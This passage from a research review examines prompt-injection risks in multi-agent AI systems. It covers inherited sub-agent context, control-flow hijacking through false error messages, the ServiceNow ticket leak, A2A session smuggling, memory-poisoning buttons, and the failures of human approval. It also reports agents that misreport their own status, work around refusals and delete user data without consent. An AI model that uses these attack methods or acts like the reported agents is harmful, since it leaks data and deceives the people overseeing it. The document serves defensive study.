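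According to OpenClaw's guide, sub-agents start without the parent's conversation unless the parent requests a fork of it. The main exception is a sub-agent tied to its own chat thread, which gets a fork by default. Discord is the only channel that supports such threads, and Cai and colleagues ran their experiments on a Discord server, so their result may apply mainly to sub-agents in threads. The defaults may also have changed, since the guide seems to cover a later version than the one they tested.

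### When the parent removes the payload

A sub-agent usually runs while its parent does other work, and their contexts can start to differ. Suppose the invoice agent forks a sub-agent at 10:00. At 10:05 the user notices the false line and has it removed from the parent's context. The sub-agent's copy from 10:00 still includes the line, so it may send the invoices at 10:10.

In the model's notation, the sub-agent starts with m(b) = m(a) at time t₀. If the parent removes ε at a later time t₁, ε remains in m(b). Giving the sub-agent only a short brief doesn't solve this problem, because a brief that contains the false preference also stays unchanged. Ordinary corrections can also fail to reach a sub-agent that is already working. If the user changes the deadline or withdraws permission to pay a bill, the sub-agent may continue under the old instructions.

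Cai and colleagues derived the case of the removed payload from their model. In their simpler experiment, the main agent checked a file marked as safe and recorded that it had passed, while a sub-agent changed the same file to mark it as compromised. The record still listed the file as safe because OpenClaw hadn't told either agent what the other had done. This is a familiar problem when two programs use one file at the same time. The result supports the claim that the agents' views can diverge, but the researchers didn't remove a payload from a parent and then observe its sub-agent acting on it.

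Other products' documentation makes the case plausible. In Claude Code, compacting the main conversation doesn't change the sub-agents' transcripts, so a line that drops out of the parent's summary can remain in a fork. A parent can still send a correction or stop the sub-agent. In Hermes, however, a correction waits until the sub-agent reaches the end of a step, and it never takes effect if the sub-agent finishes first. Hermes then notifies the parent that the message didn't arrive, but by then the invoices may have been sent.

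### Extra tools and stopped siblings

A contaminated sub-agent can do more damage if it has tools it doesn't need. A sub-agent that only names and files invoices has no use for a command line, but OpenClaw would normally let it use one if the main agent could. In their test, Cai and colleagues created a sub-agent for an unrelated purpose and instructed it to run a disguised malicious program. The sub-agent ran the program and set it to run again each time the user logged in. OpenClaw didn't block any of these steps or ask for approval.

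The researchers had enabled command-line access for the experiment, so this wasn't quite OpenClaw's standard configuration. They also disguised the program to get around the model provider's guardrails. The framework placed no limit on the sub-agent, but the model might have refused a more obvious request.

The fourth weakness is that a sub-agent can stop another sub-agent it did not create. Cai and colleagues had OpenClaw create two sub-agents to follow the price of Bitcoin. One was session-based, meaning it keeps a conversation going over many turns, and the other was task-oriented, meaning it does a single piece of work and returns the result. They told the session-based sub-agent to stop the task-oriented one, and it complied, although it was neither that agent's parent nor the main agent. An attacker could use this to shut down a sub-agent that was checking the others' work. A user may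 well notice that something has stopped, so this attack is less hidden than an inherited rule.

Hermes and Agent Zero avoided this weakness because they had no session-based sub-agents. Their sub-agents also started from a role-specific prompt instead of a full copy of the conversation. Cai and colleagues attributed these advantages mostly to missing features, and warned that new features could bring the weaknesses back. That judgement may now be a little harsh on Hermes, whose current limits look deliberate. According to Nous Research's current guide, sub-agents inherit the parent's tools so that the model can't give them powers the parent lacks, and they can't write to shared memory or send messages. These limits still don't match each sub-agent's tools to its role, which Cai and colleagues' second rule requires.

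### Does the choice of model matter?

Cai and colleagues repeated their OpenClaw tests with models from five companies: MiniMax M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. The main weaknesses appeared in all five. The researchers concluded that changing the model does not meaningfully improve security, and proposed changes to the framework instead.

The conclusion is sound for copied context, because if the harness copies the parent's conversation, the payload reaches the sub-agent whichever model runs it. The conclusion is weaker about whether the sub-agent then complies. The experiments were demonstrations without success rates, so they can't show whether one model complied every time and another only occasionally. They also didn't include Claude, which resisted injections better than the other models tested by Naik and colleagues and by Pulipaka and colleagues.

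The formal model tracks which agents have the payload, but not whether they act on it. An agent that has the payload may recognise it, ignore it or lack the tools to act on it. As with a poisoned memory, the chance of harm is the product of the rates at each stage, which here are receiving the payload and acting on it. Full copying raises the first rate to 1 but does not determine the second.

When Claude Sonnet 4 ran every agent in the main OMNI-LEAK test, it often identified the planted text as suspicious, and the private data never reached the attacker. When Naik and colleagues kept Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator but used GPT-4.1 mini for the other agents, the attack succeeded about once in 6 to 16 requests, because GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose. When they swapped the two models, the attack worked in only two of six combinations of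 database and attack type, about once in 84 requests in one and once in 250 in the other.

Claude Sonnet 4's resistance also depended on the action it was asked to take. When Naik and colleagues removed the email agent and changed the goal to copying the data into the public table, the attack succeeded about once in every 78 to 500 requests. They suggest that safety training had made the model more wary of suspicious emails than of database changes.

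The sub-agent's task probably also matters. In the memory experiments, agents seldom acted on a false entry unrelated to the user's request, so the sub-agent that files invoices should be more likely to act on the false preference than one that tells jokes about history. The joke-telling sub-agent did follow its inherited rule, but only after a message contained the keyword.

A sub-agent may also be less likely to refuse a malicious instruction when it comes from another agent. Cai and colleagues cite an experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues in which models complied with every malicious request from another agent, including models that had resisted the same instruction when it was injected directly. If that holds for current models, a payload may be more dangerous when the parent agent rewrites it as a brief than when the parent copies it unchanged.

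Even if each agent rarely complies, the overall risk can be high when many agents have the payload. If each of the nine descendants had a 10% chance of acting on the false line, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. The real figure could be quite different because the decisions may not be independent. Nine copies of one model given the same text may tend to make the same decision, which would bring the risk closer to that of a single agent, though their different tasks and tools would make their decisions less alike. Cai and colleagues didn't measure this, and the OMNI-LEAK results don't settle it because only one agent in each run could send the email.

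## How can a sub-agent's report mislead the agent that delegated the task?

When a sub-agent finishes its task, it reports its results to the parent agent. The harness adds the report to the parent's context window, much as it adds the result of any other tool call. The parent then chooses its next step based on the report, often without having read the files or web pages the sub-agent used.

Suppose the invoice agent gives a sub-agent a clean brief to file one supplier's invoices. One invoice contains a false line saying that the user wants copies sent to an outside address, and the sub-agent mistakes this for the user's wish. It reports that it has filed twelve invoices and that the user wants copies sent to that address. The invoice agent may then send the copies itself, or repeat the false preference in its briefs to other sub-agents that never handled that supplier.

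The orchestrator is less likely to notice the problem than the sub-agent was. The sub-agent saw the line among a supplier's prices and bank details in the invoice, while the orchestrator sees it in a report from an agent it created for this job. In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that a summary can omit the origin or authority that a later decision depends on, even when every exchange between agents is valid on its own.

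### Results and status messages

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, divide what agents send each other into data and metadata. Data is the content, such as the amounts on the invoices. Metadata is status information, such as progress updates and error messages.

A sub-agent's status reports directly influence what the orchestrator does next. If a sub-agent reports that it can't open an attachment, a good orchestrator looks for another way to open it, perhaps by calling a different agent. Multi-agent systems are useful partly because they can recover from problems like this. But an attacker can write a document that looks like an error message. If the sub-agent passes the message on, the orchestrator may treat the error as real and call whichever agent seems able to fix it.

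A false error can be more convincing than an ordinary planted instruction because it seems to concern the user's own task. The orchestrator can keep pursuing the user's request and still be misled if it accepts a false account of what the request requires.

Triedman and colleagues represent a run as a sequence of actions in which the output of each action helps determine the next. The attack leaves the sequence unchanged until an agent reads the malicious document, after which the system takes the actions the attacker wants. The researchers call this control-flow hijacking and describe the sub-agent as a confused deputy, because its trusted position makes the attacker's request look legitimate.

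### Three frameworks and four models

Triedman and colleagues tested the open-source frameworks AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They ran AutoGen with three topologies, or ways of organising the agents. In Round Robin, the agents take turns in a fixed order. In Selector, a central orchestrator chooses the next agent. Magentic-One also has a central orchestrator, which keeps a written record of the task to stay on track. The researchers used CrewAI and MetaGPT in their default configurations.

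In the main test, the user asked the system to look at a web page. The page led the system to download a file, and a false error message then led it to run the file as a program. A real attacker could have used that program to control the computer. The researchers ran the attack 60 times for each combination of model and configuration.

| Configuration | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
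|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper gives average success rates of 45% to 64% for the five configurations. These may be too low, since simple averages of the rates in its table range from about 49% to 77%. Running the agents in a fixed order gave no clear protection, probably because each agent could still see part of what the others had done.

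Three ordinary prompt injections from earlier research succeeded in at most 1% of runs on the same systems. GPT-4o never ran malicious code when the user directly asked it to, but systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of the web attacks.

The contrast with ordinary injections is less decisive than it looks, because Triedman and colleagues compared older, general-purpose wording with an attack they had designed for these systems. The memory experiments showed how much wording can matter. By the usual definition, a false error that makes an agent act for a stranger is also an indirect prompt injection. The near-zero rate for ordinary injections therefore shows that a system can pass a standard injection test and still be easy to hijack.

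The success rate also depended on how the attack was delivered. When a single page contained both the false message and the program, the average success rate in AutoGen fell to about 20%. The attack still worked in roughly a third of runs when the page showed its text only as an image. Stealing data took more steps than running a program and succeeded less often. On CrewAI with GPT-4o in every role, the web version of the data theft worked in 27% of runs, compared with 62% for the attack in the table.

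All four models date from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to agents in late 2026.

### When an agent refuses but the system continues

In several runs, an agent recognised the danger and the attack succeeded anyway. In one AutoGen run, the code-writing agent refused to produce the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote one, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it.

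In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent also identified the program as malicious and wrote warnings beside the code. But in its status message it reported to the orchestrator only that its step had succeeded, and the orchestrator told it to run the code.

An orchestrator can also disregard its own safety concerns. In another CrewAI run, it reasoned that running the file might be unsafe and decided to find a safe way to read it. It tested its method on a dummy file, noticed that this wasn't the file the user had asked for, then went back to the original and ran the attacker's program.

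Triedman and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but the examples show a weakness in relying on refusal as a safeguard. A refusal stops one agent's action, and an orchestrator built to recover from failures may then treat it as another failure to work around.

### Attacks that pass through memory and back

In July 2025, the security company Trail of Bits published *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a set of demonstrations based on this research. The company rebuilt the basic attack with Google's Agent Development Kit. A web-browsing agent read a malicious page and passed the attacker's code to another agent, which ran it.

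In one demonstration that added memory, the browsing agent saved a false user preference from one page, and that preference later made it hand over code from a second page. The user's two requests were separate, so checking only the second could have missed where the problem began.

Another demonstration used a loop between the two agents. The code agent could create web pages that the browsing agent could read, so an injected instruction that reached the code agent could return to the browsing agent as new content. The attack planted a lasting preference that affected the user's next request.

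Trail of Bits also gave the browsing agent a security check that used a model to inspect text from web pages. The check missed text planted in the web address that the user supplied, because it did not inspect the address. These demonstrations don't include success rates, but they show why a check on one agent's web input can't protect the whole system, since the same false instruction might arrive from a user, a memory or another agent.

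### The ServiceNow case

A similar weakness appeared in a commercial product. ServiceNow sells companies software for managing support tickets and other internal work, and its Now Assist agents can find and call on each other. AppOmni, which sells security software, found that a low-privileged user could exploit this with the text of a support ticket.

In the test, the attacker could create tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. The attacker planted instructions in a ticket's description. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent read the instructions, and the system brought in a second agent that could read and update records. The second agent copied a confidential ticket's contents into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read them.

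The agents could do this because they ran with the administrator's privileges, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. In other tests, AppOmni's researcher Aaron Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email data out. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was turned on in all of these tests.

Three defaults made the collaboration possible: the underlying model supported agent discovery, agents published to the same channel joined the same team, and each new agent was visible to the others. An administrator could therefore publish a harmless-looking agent without realising that it could call on a more powerful one.

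ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) quoted Costello as saying "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". That description is fair, since each component worked as designed, but the result was still a leak that the company's access rules should have prevented.

### When the other agent is malicious

In the attacks described so far, only the content was hostile. In October 2025, Unit 42 described a technique it called agent session smuggling, in which the agent that receives the task is itself malicious.

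The attack uses Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that lets agents from different organisations work together. Two agents can keep a session open and exchange several messages before the task is finished. A malicious agent can use these exchanges to send its own requests to the agent that delegated the task.

Unit 42 built two examples with a financial assistant that delegated questions about market news to a malicious research assistant. In the first, the research assistant asked harmless-looking follow-up questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed the user's earlier conversation, its own system instructions and details of its tools. In the second, the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. The research assistant still supplied the news summary, so the final answer looked normal.

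Unlike a planted document, a malicious agent can adapt its next message to the reply it receives. The user would probably not see these exchanges. They appeared in the developer's interface in Unit 42's test, but a typical chatbot would show only the final answer.

The attacker first has to get the victim's agent to connect to the malicious one, which is less likely when one company controls all the agents. Unit 42 had not seen the attack in real use, and it attributed the weakness to the trust between agents rather than to a flaw in A2A itself. The two examples show that the attack can work, but not how often it does.

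### How often injections pass between agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured several routes in a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. They tested 14 types of attack with 50 payloads each.

| Route | Average success rate | Range across attack types |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | 19% | 16% to 22% |
| Tool results and tool descriptions | 43% | 38% to 48% |
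| Messages between agents | 31% | 26% to 36% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator's coordination | 28% | 24% to 32% |

The 31% includes cases where a compromised agent puts instructions in its response or formats a message to look as if it came from the system. The 28% covers attacks that spread through the orchestrator, for instance by making it send work to the wrong agent or by corrupting how it combines results.

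These figures are closer to a worst case than an average. Paul and Nandy ran each attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest of the three rates. They also revised payloads that failed in early rounds. However, all three models were old by 2026, and a more determined attacker could have kept revising.

Attacks succeeded less often here through messages between agents (31%) than through tool results (43%), which doesn't fit the idea that agents believe whatever another agent sends. The two rates may also describe different stages of an attack. If the 31% applies only after one agent is compromised, an attack that starts in a tool result and spreads to another agent would succeed about 0.43 × 0.31 = 13% of the time.

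*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) reports much stronger evidence of misplaced trust. In the experiment, which Cai and colleagues cited, models including Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 obeyed another agent's command after resisting the same command from other sources. The calling agent didn't need to disguise the command.

In that experiment, the calling agent sent the request to the agent it had called, so it is a more direct test of trust in a brief than of trust in a report. The published table records only whether each model ran the program, so a model that ran it might not do so on every attempt. Still, the result is newer than that of Triedman and colleagues, and it shows that the problem was not limited to 2024 models.

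### Do safe agents make a safe system?

These results are often taken to show that a system can be unsafe even if all its agents are safe, and this claim has good support if "safe" means that each agent passed a test on its own. The categorising agent in the ServiceNow case could not have updated the attacker's ticket without help, so a review of its own tools would have missed the leak. Lupinacci and colleagues provide the most direct support, because they kept the command the same and changed who sent it.

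A failure in a multi-agent system doesn't prove that the interaction caused it, however. In their survey, Yang and colleagues recommend removing the interaction and repeating the attack. If the result stays the same, the system has merely inherited a weakness that one agent already had. If the attack becomes less likely or less harmful, the interaction was amplifying it. If the attack disappears, the combination of agents created it. (Some properties, such as whether several agents are colluding, exist only in a group and need a different comparison.)

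By this standard, much of the evidence is incomplete. Triedman and colleagues compared their attack with direct requests and older injections, but they didn't give the same false error to a single agent with all the tools, which might also have run the program. In the ServiceNow case, one agent with the power to read and update every ticket might also have been just as easy to trick. Splitting the work between two agents failed to provide the separation an administrator might have expected, but it didn't necessarily create the danger.

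Some of the agents in these examples were also not very safe. An agent that runs any code it receives is dangerous even if nobody has tested it alone. The AutoGen run in which the coding agent refused shows that one careful agent can't protect a system from two careless ones, but it is little evidence about how a system of only careful agents would behave.

The OMNI-LEAK results suggest that a system is safer when all of its agents are careful. The main attack failed when Claude Sonnet 4 filled every role, but it sometimes worked when a weaker sub-agent reported to a Claude orchestrator.

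The survey by Yang and colleagues describes a cleaner test of whether a combination can create a failure. Researchers split an unsafe request into fragments that looked less suspicious separately, then isolated the effect of combining them by comparing one fragment with all of them together. Yang and colleagues also caution that interaction can reduce risk as well as increase it, depending on the models, the agents' roles and what the system is meant to protect.

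### When a second agent catches the error

A second agent is an obvious safeguard, since it can check the first one's work. In principle, the benefit can be large. The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = P(worker fails) × P(checker fails | worker fails)

If a worker agent and the agent checking its work each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail in 1% of cases. That rises to 10% if the checker makes the same mistake whenever the worker does, because the checker then catches none of the worker's mistakes.

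The *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* run in which a worker and its verifier both deleted the user's file came close to that bad case. Both sub-agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.5. The orchestrator, a newer MiniMax model, accepted both reports and kept both agents in charge. Its final answer summarised the page correctly but didn't mention the missing file.

The case comes from a benchmark with 27,826 valid runs and newer models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. In each task, the researchers gave one of four sub-agents a risky goal and left the other three on the user's side. The benchmark therefore measures how orchestrators handle a sub-agent with a risky goal, but not how often an injection gives a sub-agent such a goal.

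When another sub-agent's evidence contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on that response in 72% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 48% to 100% across 16 combinations of model and harness. With the OpenCode harness, it was 49% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 92% for Kimi-K3. Yet Kimi-K3 left less damage at the end than any other model with that harness, so continuing to rely on a risky sub-agent did not always lead to serious harm.

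In tasks with an unsafe response, independent checking reduced the share of cases in which the orchestrator adopted unsafe advice from 64% to 35%. When all four sub-agents responded, the risk carried through in 13% of tasks if a correction arrived before the first action, and in 57% if it arrived afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the system repaired the damage in only 4% of cases.

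The checker's model mattered too. After a correction, the orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24% of tasks when the checker and the worker came from the same model family, compared with 3% when they came from different families. This fits the idea that a checker is more useful when it doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the worker, although the orchestrator may also give more weight to a source that seems independent.

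In one OpenCode run, two sub-agents inspected an untrusted add-on. Both found code that could send information to an outside service, and the orchestrator refused to install the add-on. In another run, one of four sub-agents correctly identified a planted instruction to change a phone number in the user's contacts, but a different sub-agent had already made the change. The orchestrator never had anyone check the contacts file, and the false number stayed there.

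Additional agents help only if their findings reach the orchestrator and affect its decision. When one response recommended a dangerous action and the orchestrator consulted all four sub-agents, a safer response was available in 84% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25%. The orchestrator could see a safer response in 66% of tasks with the OpenCode harness but only 20% with the OpenClaw harness, even when OpenClaw had started every requested sub-agent.

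## When does human confirmation fail to stop an injected action?

If every agent in a system misses an injected instruction, the user can still stop the resulting action by refusing to approve it. This works only if the harness shows the user the harmful action before it happens and the user can tell from the request that something is wrong.

### What the user sees

The false line in the supplier's invoice has to pass several points before the copies go out, and the harness could ask for approval at any of them. Products differ, but the requests would look roughly like this:

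| Point of confirmation | What the user sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before a memory write | The new entry, such as a preference for sending copies to an address | That the preference came from a supplier's attachment |
| Before a tool call | The tool, the recipient and perhaps the attached files | Why the agent chose that recipient |
| Before a delegation | A plan, or a short description of the sub-agent's task | The full brief, and which parts of it the user asked for |
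| Before a sub-agent's action | One action, such as sending an email | The brief behind the action, and where the brief got the address |

None of these requests shows the user where the proposed action came from. By the time a sub-agent tries to send the email, the address may have passed through a stored preference, a plan and a brief, each of which looks like part of the user's own work.

Confirmation can also fail because the request is too vague or too technical for the user to judge. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later action. A request to run a command includes the detail, but often in a form that few people can interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a setup script, where approval authorises whatever code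 the script contains. Uninformative requests played a part in 31 of the 290 reports that paper studied.

### Actions that never reach the user

Most products let an agent take some actions without asking, because an agent that asked before opening each file would be too tiresome to use. An attacker then needs only an action that doesn't require approval. In the GitHub Copilot settings flaw, for example, Copilot could edit without approval the file that controlled approvals.

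A check in Snowflake's coding agent, Cortex Code, failed to recognise an unsafe action and let it run without the user's consent. CVE Program's *Improper Command Detection Logic Allows RCE in Cortex Code Command-Line Interface* (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2026-6442, affecting versions before 1.0.25. In one test run described in PromptArmor's *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware*, a sub-agent had already carried out the action by the time the main agent warned the user against it.

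Willison (2026), commenting on PromptArmor's findings, wrote that he had seen similar lists of "safe" commands in many agent tools and didn't trust them at all.

Users also change which actions need confirmation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without confirmation. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests switched off. If the invoice agent's user had once clicked "don't ask again" for email, the agent would send the copies without asking.

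Some products turn repeated approvals into a standing permission. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) advise against this because repeated approvals may reflect fatigue more than a settled preference. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115.

### Approval by habit

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. This isn't by itself evidence of carelessness, since most of the requests are presumably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no to something they have read.

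Anthropic also tested attention more directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study but didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

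Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used these results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a practice environment where a mistake had no consequences for them, and some might have been more careful with their own files. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were the same throughout.

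In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet, outside services and connected tools, which are the usual ways for data to leave a system.

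Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were only slightly less likely than the rest to often approve some actions without a close look (61% compared with 67%). Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to do so than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). Heavier use of agents could explain both the knowledge and the habit, but the association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These figures are self-reported, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

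People do better when they can understand the request and have nothing else to do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. No attacker prompted them, but the user faced much the same choice as with an injected action. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those seven actions.

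Nearly all of Yan's participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many real users might welcome. Excluding that action, the approval rate falls to 32%. Yan's requests described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, and participants had no work of their own to finish. Both conditions probably helped them refuse much more often than Anthropic's testers did.

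### Do people notice a hijacked agent?

A user who suspects that someone else is influencing an agent can refuse everything it proposes. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how often people become suspicious in *Are You Sure?*. They gave 303 participants ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, and an agent that an attacker had compromised through planted text, poisoned memory or an altered tool. Afterwards they asked the participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

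With a single security notice at the start, participants noticed a problem in 8.6% of cases. This rose to 20% with a reminder beside every reply, and to 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced something suspicious. Far fewer could say what was wrong (2.7% with the opening notice and 17.2% with the alert). The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the gap between 20% and 25% is weak evidence that the alert works better than the reminder.

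The alert helped most when people could check the problem quickly. In a cover letter task, it raised the share of participants who noticed the attack from 6.3% to 40%. In the email task, where the agent leaked personal information and deleted the evidence, the share rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Some participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing the warnings, which they took as a sign of a well-protected system.

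In an earlier experiment, *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), people were as willing to delegate tasks after watching agents under attack as they had been before, perhaps because they hadn't recognised the attacks.

### One approval for many actions

Suppose the user approves a sensible plan to file this month's invoices, using one sub-agent for each supplier. The orchestrator then writes the copying rule into each brief. The user never approved the copying, but the sub-agents can't easily tell it apart from the filing that the user did approve.

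Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that everything in a sub-agent's brief looks fully authorised to the sub-agent. Claude Code's automated check therefore examines a task when the orchestrator delegates it, while the task is still recognisable as the agent's choice. It checks again when the sub-agent returns, in case something the sub-agent read has compromised it, but by then it can only add a warning to the sub-agent's report. If the sub-agent has already sent the invoices, the warning cannot prevent the leak. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes asking for confirmation after an irreversible action as notification, not control.

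In Claude Code, a parent agent's messages don't count as the user's permission, so the user should still be asked before a sub-agent does something sensitive. But the user, too, may treat their approval of the plan as covering more than it did, and see an email from one of its sub-agents as just another step.

Automated approvers also make this mistake. When Anthropic tested its check on 52 real actions that went further than an employee wanted, the check let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but treated a vague request, or an earlier approval of something similar, as consent. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. For example, the invoice agent is allowed to send email, but the user may not want this particular email sent.

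### When the cause is sessions old

A false memory can make the harmful request look like the user's own idea. Suppose the agent stored the copying rule in May without asking the user. In June it requests approval to send twelve invoices to the outside address and explains that this follows the user's saved preference. The explanation matches the agent's memory. To see the problem, the user would have to connect the request to an attachment that the agent opened a month earlier.

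Even a short delay can obscure the link between an action and its cause. In the Gemini demonstration, a delay of one turn was enough for the user's ordinary reply to pass as consent. If the user approves the copies in June, both the user and the agent may see the stored record of sending them as a precedent in July.

Most of the measured results cover short periods. Li and colleagues included three attacks on memory, but each participant took part for only about 40 minutes. In one, a poisoned knowledge base led a coding agent to recommend a malicious software package. None of the participants with technical expertise noticed, while 8.1% of the others did. Users would presumably do no better if the poisoning had happened weeks earlier.

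### When confirmation works better

Much of this evidence concerns frequent requests that are hard to read, and a system can send fewer and better ones. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the check to an action's impact. The agent might only log low-risk steps, but show a preview and wait for approval before a payment, a deletion or a message to an outsider. It should also prefer actions that the user can undo, such as saving a draft, because the user can't recall an invoice once it reaches a stranger's inbox.

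*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both name approval fatigue as a core weakness. It also cites Anthropic usage data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt their agents more often, so they already seem to be moving towards a different kind of supervision. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

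Asking for confirmation less often isn't enough by itself. Yan let 35 participants set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. Most chose to have the agent ask them each time. The group that set rules approved 67% of the requests for actions beyond their instructions, compared with 40% among participants who had to decide on every action. The comparison is imperfect because the first group saw only the actions their rules sent them, and Yan recruited some of its members later. But it doesn't support the idea that people refuse more when they receive fewer requests.

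The confirmation request also has to come from software that the injection can't influence. Yan recalls a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox. Such an instruction is only text in the context window, so the agent may not follow it. A compromised agent that writes its own confirmation request can also leave out the detail that would reveal the attack. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested this using language models as approvers, with no human participants. The models caught 30% of attacks when the agent described the action and 98% when trusted software described it.

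An agent may also repeat a refused request, and the risk of approval adds up with each attempt, as it does across many sub-agents. A reviewer who misses only 10% of harmful requests, independently each time, has an 88% chance of approving at least one out of 20. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, found the same problem in a simulation and propose denying all further requests once an agent reaches a fixed limit. A limit of three requests would reduce the 88% to 27%. But their simulated reviewer starts out catching 90% of harmful requests, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%. At that rate, the first request alone would succeed 86% of the time, so limiting repeats could not help much.

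The simulation gives a better case for adding human confirmation to permissions enforced by software. Asking a person about only the most severe actions added nothing, because the software had already blocked them all. Also asking about less severe actions whenever the agent had read untrusted content cut the success rate of a fully compromised model from 23% to 9%. This added about 0.6 confirmation requests per ordinary task. The simulation again modeled the reviewer optimistically, but the result suggests that an action's origin can be as useful a reason to ask as its severity.

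Li and colleagues recommend showing the user that origin and a quick way to check it, although they didn't test the idea. When asking for confirmation, the invoice agent could tell the user that the outside address appears only in a supplier's attachment and that the user has never mentioned it. Most people could answer such a request in a few seconds. But to include this information in June, the system would have to store the source with the memory in May and keep it in every plan and brief that used the address.

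## Have attackers used these techniques outside the laboratory?

People outside research have planted instructions for AI agents on live web pages, in links and in the replies of a commercial cloud service. There is much less public evidence that these instructions have harmed anyone.

### Three grades of evidence

Demonstrations by researchers, such as EchoLeak or the attacks on ChatGPT's memory, show that an attack can work on a real product, but not that anyone else has used it. In November 2026, for instance, researchers at NebuSec used a malicious web page to take over Meta's Muse and gain access to private chats, according to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026). NebuSec says the flaws are now fixed.

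Planted text on a real website or in a real email is stronger evidence, because it shows that someone tried an attack. But the text may never have reached an agent, or the agent may have ignored it.

Confirming that an attack had a victim requires evidence that a particular agent obeyed a stranger's instruction and that this caused harm. In the invoice example, a business would have to discover that its agent had sent invoices to an unknown address, and then trace this to the false line in the supplier's attachment.

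### Companies that want assistants to remember them

Microsoft (2026) published good evidence in February that companies try to influence assistants' memories. Its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts written for this purpose by 31 companies, in industries including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one sold security products.

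The prompts were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button opens the user's assistant with a message already filled in. The message asks for the summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. Some messages contained whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to store. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools for making such buttons. Promoters advertise these tools as a way to get a website into AI memory.

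Unlike the attack in the supplier's invoice, this one arrives as the user's own message, so an assistant that treats documents with suspicion could still obey it. A provenance record would help only if it showed that the message came from a link.

Microsoft counted prompts but did not count clicks or poisoned memories. It used a made-up website to show that an assistant could save such an entry, but didn't measure how often the companies' prompts succeeded or whether they changed later recommendations. Its example of a finance chief who signs a multi-year contract on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical. Microsoft reported that success varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had previously reported in Copilot could no longer be reproduced.

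The count of 50 prompts probably understates the number of attempts, because the review covered links in email, while the buttons are mainly on websites.

### Instructions on live web pages

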